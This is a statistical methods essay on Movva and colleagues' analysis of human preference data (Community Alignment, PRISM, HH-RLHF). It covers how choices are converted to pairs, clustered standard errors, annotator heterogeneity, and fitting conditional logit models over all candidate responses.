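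Movva and colleagues do not state how they turned Community Alignment's choices among four responses into pairs. Movva's guide to the accompanying code, *What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF)*, describes the required input as a table with one prompt, two responses and a yes-or-no label per row, so the conversion happens before the program runs. The paper weakly suggests that each choice became one pair. It describes annotators with fewer than 100 annotations as the less active half, and the median annotator made 67 choices, which would give 201 pairs if the winner were paired with all three losers. However, the researchers also removed non-English conversations, which changes the counts.

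Under the Plackett–Luce model, estimates are consistent whether the winner is paired with every loser or with one random loser, so uncertainty about the conversion to pairs mainly affects the error bars.

The paper does not describe clustering standard errors in its main regressions. Movva and colleagues bootstrap the intervals in their comparison of datasets, but do not specify whether they resampled pairs, conversations or people. The interpretability company Goodfire, which offers a similar analysis of preference pairs, warns that its z-scores are inflated because the pairs are linked, and recommends using them to rank effects rather than as literal significance tests. That advice is sensible here too, especially for small effects. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 features were significant.

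The code has an optional setting that keeps linked rows together when it splits data into training and validation sets.

### What top against bottom does to an effect size

Selecting the extremes exaggerates both the differences between responses and the effect of a feature. Suppose a feature doubles a response's weight in the Plackett–Luce model, so the true odds in its favour are 2:1. The table shows the odds an analyst would find by keeping only the best and worst of four responses.

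| Responses with the feature | True odds | Odds from best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 2:1 | 4:1 |
| 2 of 4 | 2:1 | 3.6:1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2:1 | 3.2:1 |

At odds of 2:1, the response with the feature wins 67% of the time and the one without it 33%, a difference of 33 percentage points. At 4:1, the difference is 60 points. An effect measured on PRISM's opening turns could therefore look nearly twice as large as the same effect in a dataset of ordinary pairs. Later turns don't exaggerate the effect in this way, so a coefficient fitted to both kinds of turn mixes the two and is hard to interpret.

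In these examples the feature still helps whichever pairs the analyst keeps, so the finding that some preferences reverse between datasets is more reliable than any comparison of how strong those preferences are. PRISM's ratings would also allow a better analysis, since they rank all the candidates, apart from ties.

### What is lost without the history

The features describe only the responses. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt barely improved prediction on average. AUC was 0.717 with the response embeddings alone, 0.722 with the prompt added, and 0.726 with interaction terms, which let the effect of a response depend on the prompt. The researchers suggest that the prompt adds so little because responses often reveal what it asked for. On HH-RLHF, however, the interaction terms raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

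Both candidate responses share the same conversation history, so the history, like a judge's age, can affect the choice between them only by changing how much a feature of the response counts. A regression can't detect this unless it includes terms for interactions between the history and the features of the response.

Adding the conversation history to a model can barely improve its accuracy even when the history reverses a preference. Suppose the user has asked for shorter answers at 2% of turns, and the shorter response wins 90% of the time at those turns and 40% of the time at the rest. A model that ignores the history always predicts that the longer response will win, and is right 59% of the time. A model that accounts for the requests is right 60.6% of the time. The gain is only 1.6 percentage points, but the first model is wrong at 90% of the turns where the user has asked for shorter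 answers.

Something similar probably happened in Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. About 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. In one, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of having one. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

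### How much people differ

Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much each feature's effect varies between people. They fitted a separate regression for each annotator and assumed that the true slopes for a feature follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. Sampling error makes the estimated slopes vary more than the true ones, so they subtracted the variation it would produce.

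Annotators disagreed most about the use of prose instead of a bulleted list, which had a mean of −0.37 and a spread of 0.42. The next largest spread was 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

These spreads also show how much clustering by annotator would matter. When the odds are close to even, the contributions that two labels from the same person make to the coefficient have a correlation of about τ²/4. The design effects below assume 67 labels per annotator.

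| Feature | Mean effect β | Spread τ | Correlation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 0.044 | 3.9 |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| No mention of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 1.1 |

The correlation of 0.05 that the earlier calculations assumed for Community Alignment is therefore about right for the most divisive feature and too high for the others. The standard error for prose should be about twice the ordinary one. The larger standard error hardly affects the conclusion that people prefer lists on average, because the dataset has so many annotators.

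Treating labels as independent matters more for comparisons between groups. Movva and colleagues used a test that does this to check whether effects differ by age, country, education, gender and politics. With such a test, the effect of prose would appear to differ between two random groups of annotators at the 5% level about a third of the time. They report a gender difference for prose with a p-value of 0.000005. Correcting for a design effect of 3.9 would raise this to about 0.02, assuming that the test compared two groups, which is not convincing when there are 31 features to test. The strongest political difference, in preferences for cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details, would easily remain significant after the correction.

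Small spreads are less reliable than large ones. Movva and colleagues checked their estimates of τ on annotators with at least 200 annotations. If an annotator's 200 annotations were pairs from only 67 choices, and the regression treated them as independent, a feature that everyone valued equally would appear to have a spread of about 0.14. Removing the same excess variance from the estimate for prose would lower its spread only from 0.42 to 0.40.

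To test whether the differences are useful, Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to the less active annotators. They then adjusted the slope for prose for each active annotator, using one to 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted the person's choices in the rest. With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%. When there were few conversations to learn from, choosing the examples in which the feature was strongest gave larger gains. They calculated the error bars by resampling annotators, which is the right method for judging whether personalisation would help other people.

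The gain is modest partly because a few conversations provide little evidence about one person. The method starts from the average slope and moves towards the person's own slope as evidence accumulates. At 2.6 choices per conversation and one pair per choice, the person's own labels should get about 10% of the weight after one conversation and 65% after 16. For a feature with a spread of 0.22, they would get only 34% after 16. Adjusting only the most divisive feature is therefore sensible when data is limited.

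### Why features of differences need not add up

To use all four candidates at once, an analyst needs a utility for each response. The features from the sparse autoencoder describe differences between two responses, so they don't provide a utility for each one.

The difference between the embeddings of A and B plus the difference between those of B and C equals the difference between those of A and C. Feature values may not add up this way, because the autoencoder sets small ones to zero, and small differences that disappear in two comparisons may add up to a large one in the third.

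Suppose three responses have these scores, and each point is worth 0.1 in log-odds for examples and 0.2 for brevity:

| Response | Examples | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

If the autoencoder removes any difference smaller than 2.5, it keeps A's advantage over B of 3 in examples but removes B's advantage of 2 in brevity. The model therefore predicts that A beats B, with log-odds of 0.3. It predicts that B beats C for the same reason. But both differences between A and C exceed 2.5, so the log-odds of A beating C are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the model predicts that C beats A, which completes a cycle that no set of utilities can produce.

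Real people may also overlook small differences, so the cycle is not necessarily a bad prediction. But it does mean that these features can't be used directly in a model that gives each response a utility. Scoring each response separately and then subtracting the scores solves this, because the differences then always add up. An analyst could train the autoencoder on single responses, but it would probably use many of its features to represent the topic of the prompt, which all the candidates share. It seems better to discover features from differences, as Movva and colleagues do, and then have an AI model score each response separately on the resulting descriptions.

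### Using every candidate in a choice

With such scores, an analyst can fit a conditional logit, which predicts the winner from all the candidates shown:

P(i chosen) = e^(β·x_i) / Σ e^(β·x_j)

The sum runs over all the candidates in the choice event, x_i contains the features of response i, and β contains their weights. This is the first pick of the Plackett–Luce model, with utility as a weighted sum of features. With two candidates, it becomes the usual logistic regression on the difference in features. For Community Alignment, the analysis would go as follows:

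1. Make one row for each candidate, with identifiers for the choice event, conversation and annotator, and the turn number.
2. Score each response separately on length and every other feature.
3. Multiply some features by facts about the history, such as whether the user has asked for a shorter answer.
4. Fit all the weights together, counting each choice once.
5. For each choice, subtract the average features that the model expected from the features of the chosen response. Add these differences up for each annotator and use the totals in the cluster-robust formula.
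6. Let the weights of divisive features vary between annotators if the goal is to predict individual choices.

For PRISM's opening turns, the analyst could fit the whole ranking or split it into all its pairs. The clustering would be the same.

The conditional logit still assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. An analyst can partly check this assumption by removing the default response that Zhang and colleagues put in every opening set, along with every choice in which people picked it, and refitting the model. If the assumption holds, the weights should change only by chance.

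### One conversation, counted three ways

In the earlier three-turn conversation about lending money to a brother, the woman sees four responses at each turn, one with a list and three in prose. She picks the list at the first two turns and prose at the third, where she has asked for a draft message and a list would be odd.

The list wins six of the nine pairs that match a winner with a loser, three at each of the first two turns, and loses one at the third. The other two pairs at the third turn compare prose with prose, so they contain no information about lists. The pairwise regression therefore estimates the list's odds of winning at 6:1.

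The conditional logit gives the same answer. If a list has w times the weight of a prose response, it wins against three prose responses with probability w / (w + 3). She picked the list in two of the three choices, so w is 6. The two methods differ in how much evidence they count. The regression on pairs uses nine labels, but these come from only three choices, which are worth at most about 4.5 independent comparisons if the responses are evenly matched.

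Suppose 100 annotators each have a conversation like this and together pick the list in 200 of their 300 choices. The estimate is again 6:1, or 1.79 in log-odds.

| Analysis | What it treats as independent | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on pairs | 900 pairs | 0.11 |
| Conditional logit | 300 choices | 0.12 |
| Conditional logit, clustered by annotator | 100 annotators | Up to 0.21 |

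The last figure applies if two thirds of the annotators always pick the list and the rest never do. Each annotator's second and third choices then add no information, so a conversation's nine pairs give only as much information as a single choice. If annotators are less consistent, the clustered error is smaller.

To detect that the woman wanted prose for the message, which none of these error bars shows, the analyst has to let the weight of a list depend on whether the user asked for a draft. If everyone chose as she did, the 6:1 would be an average of a strong preference for lists when people want advice and a strong preference for prose when they want a message to send.
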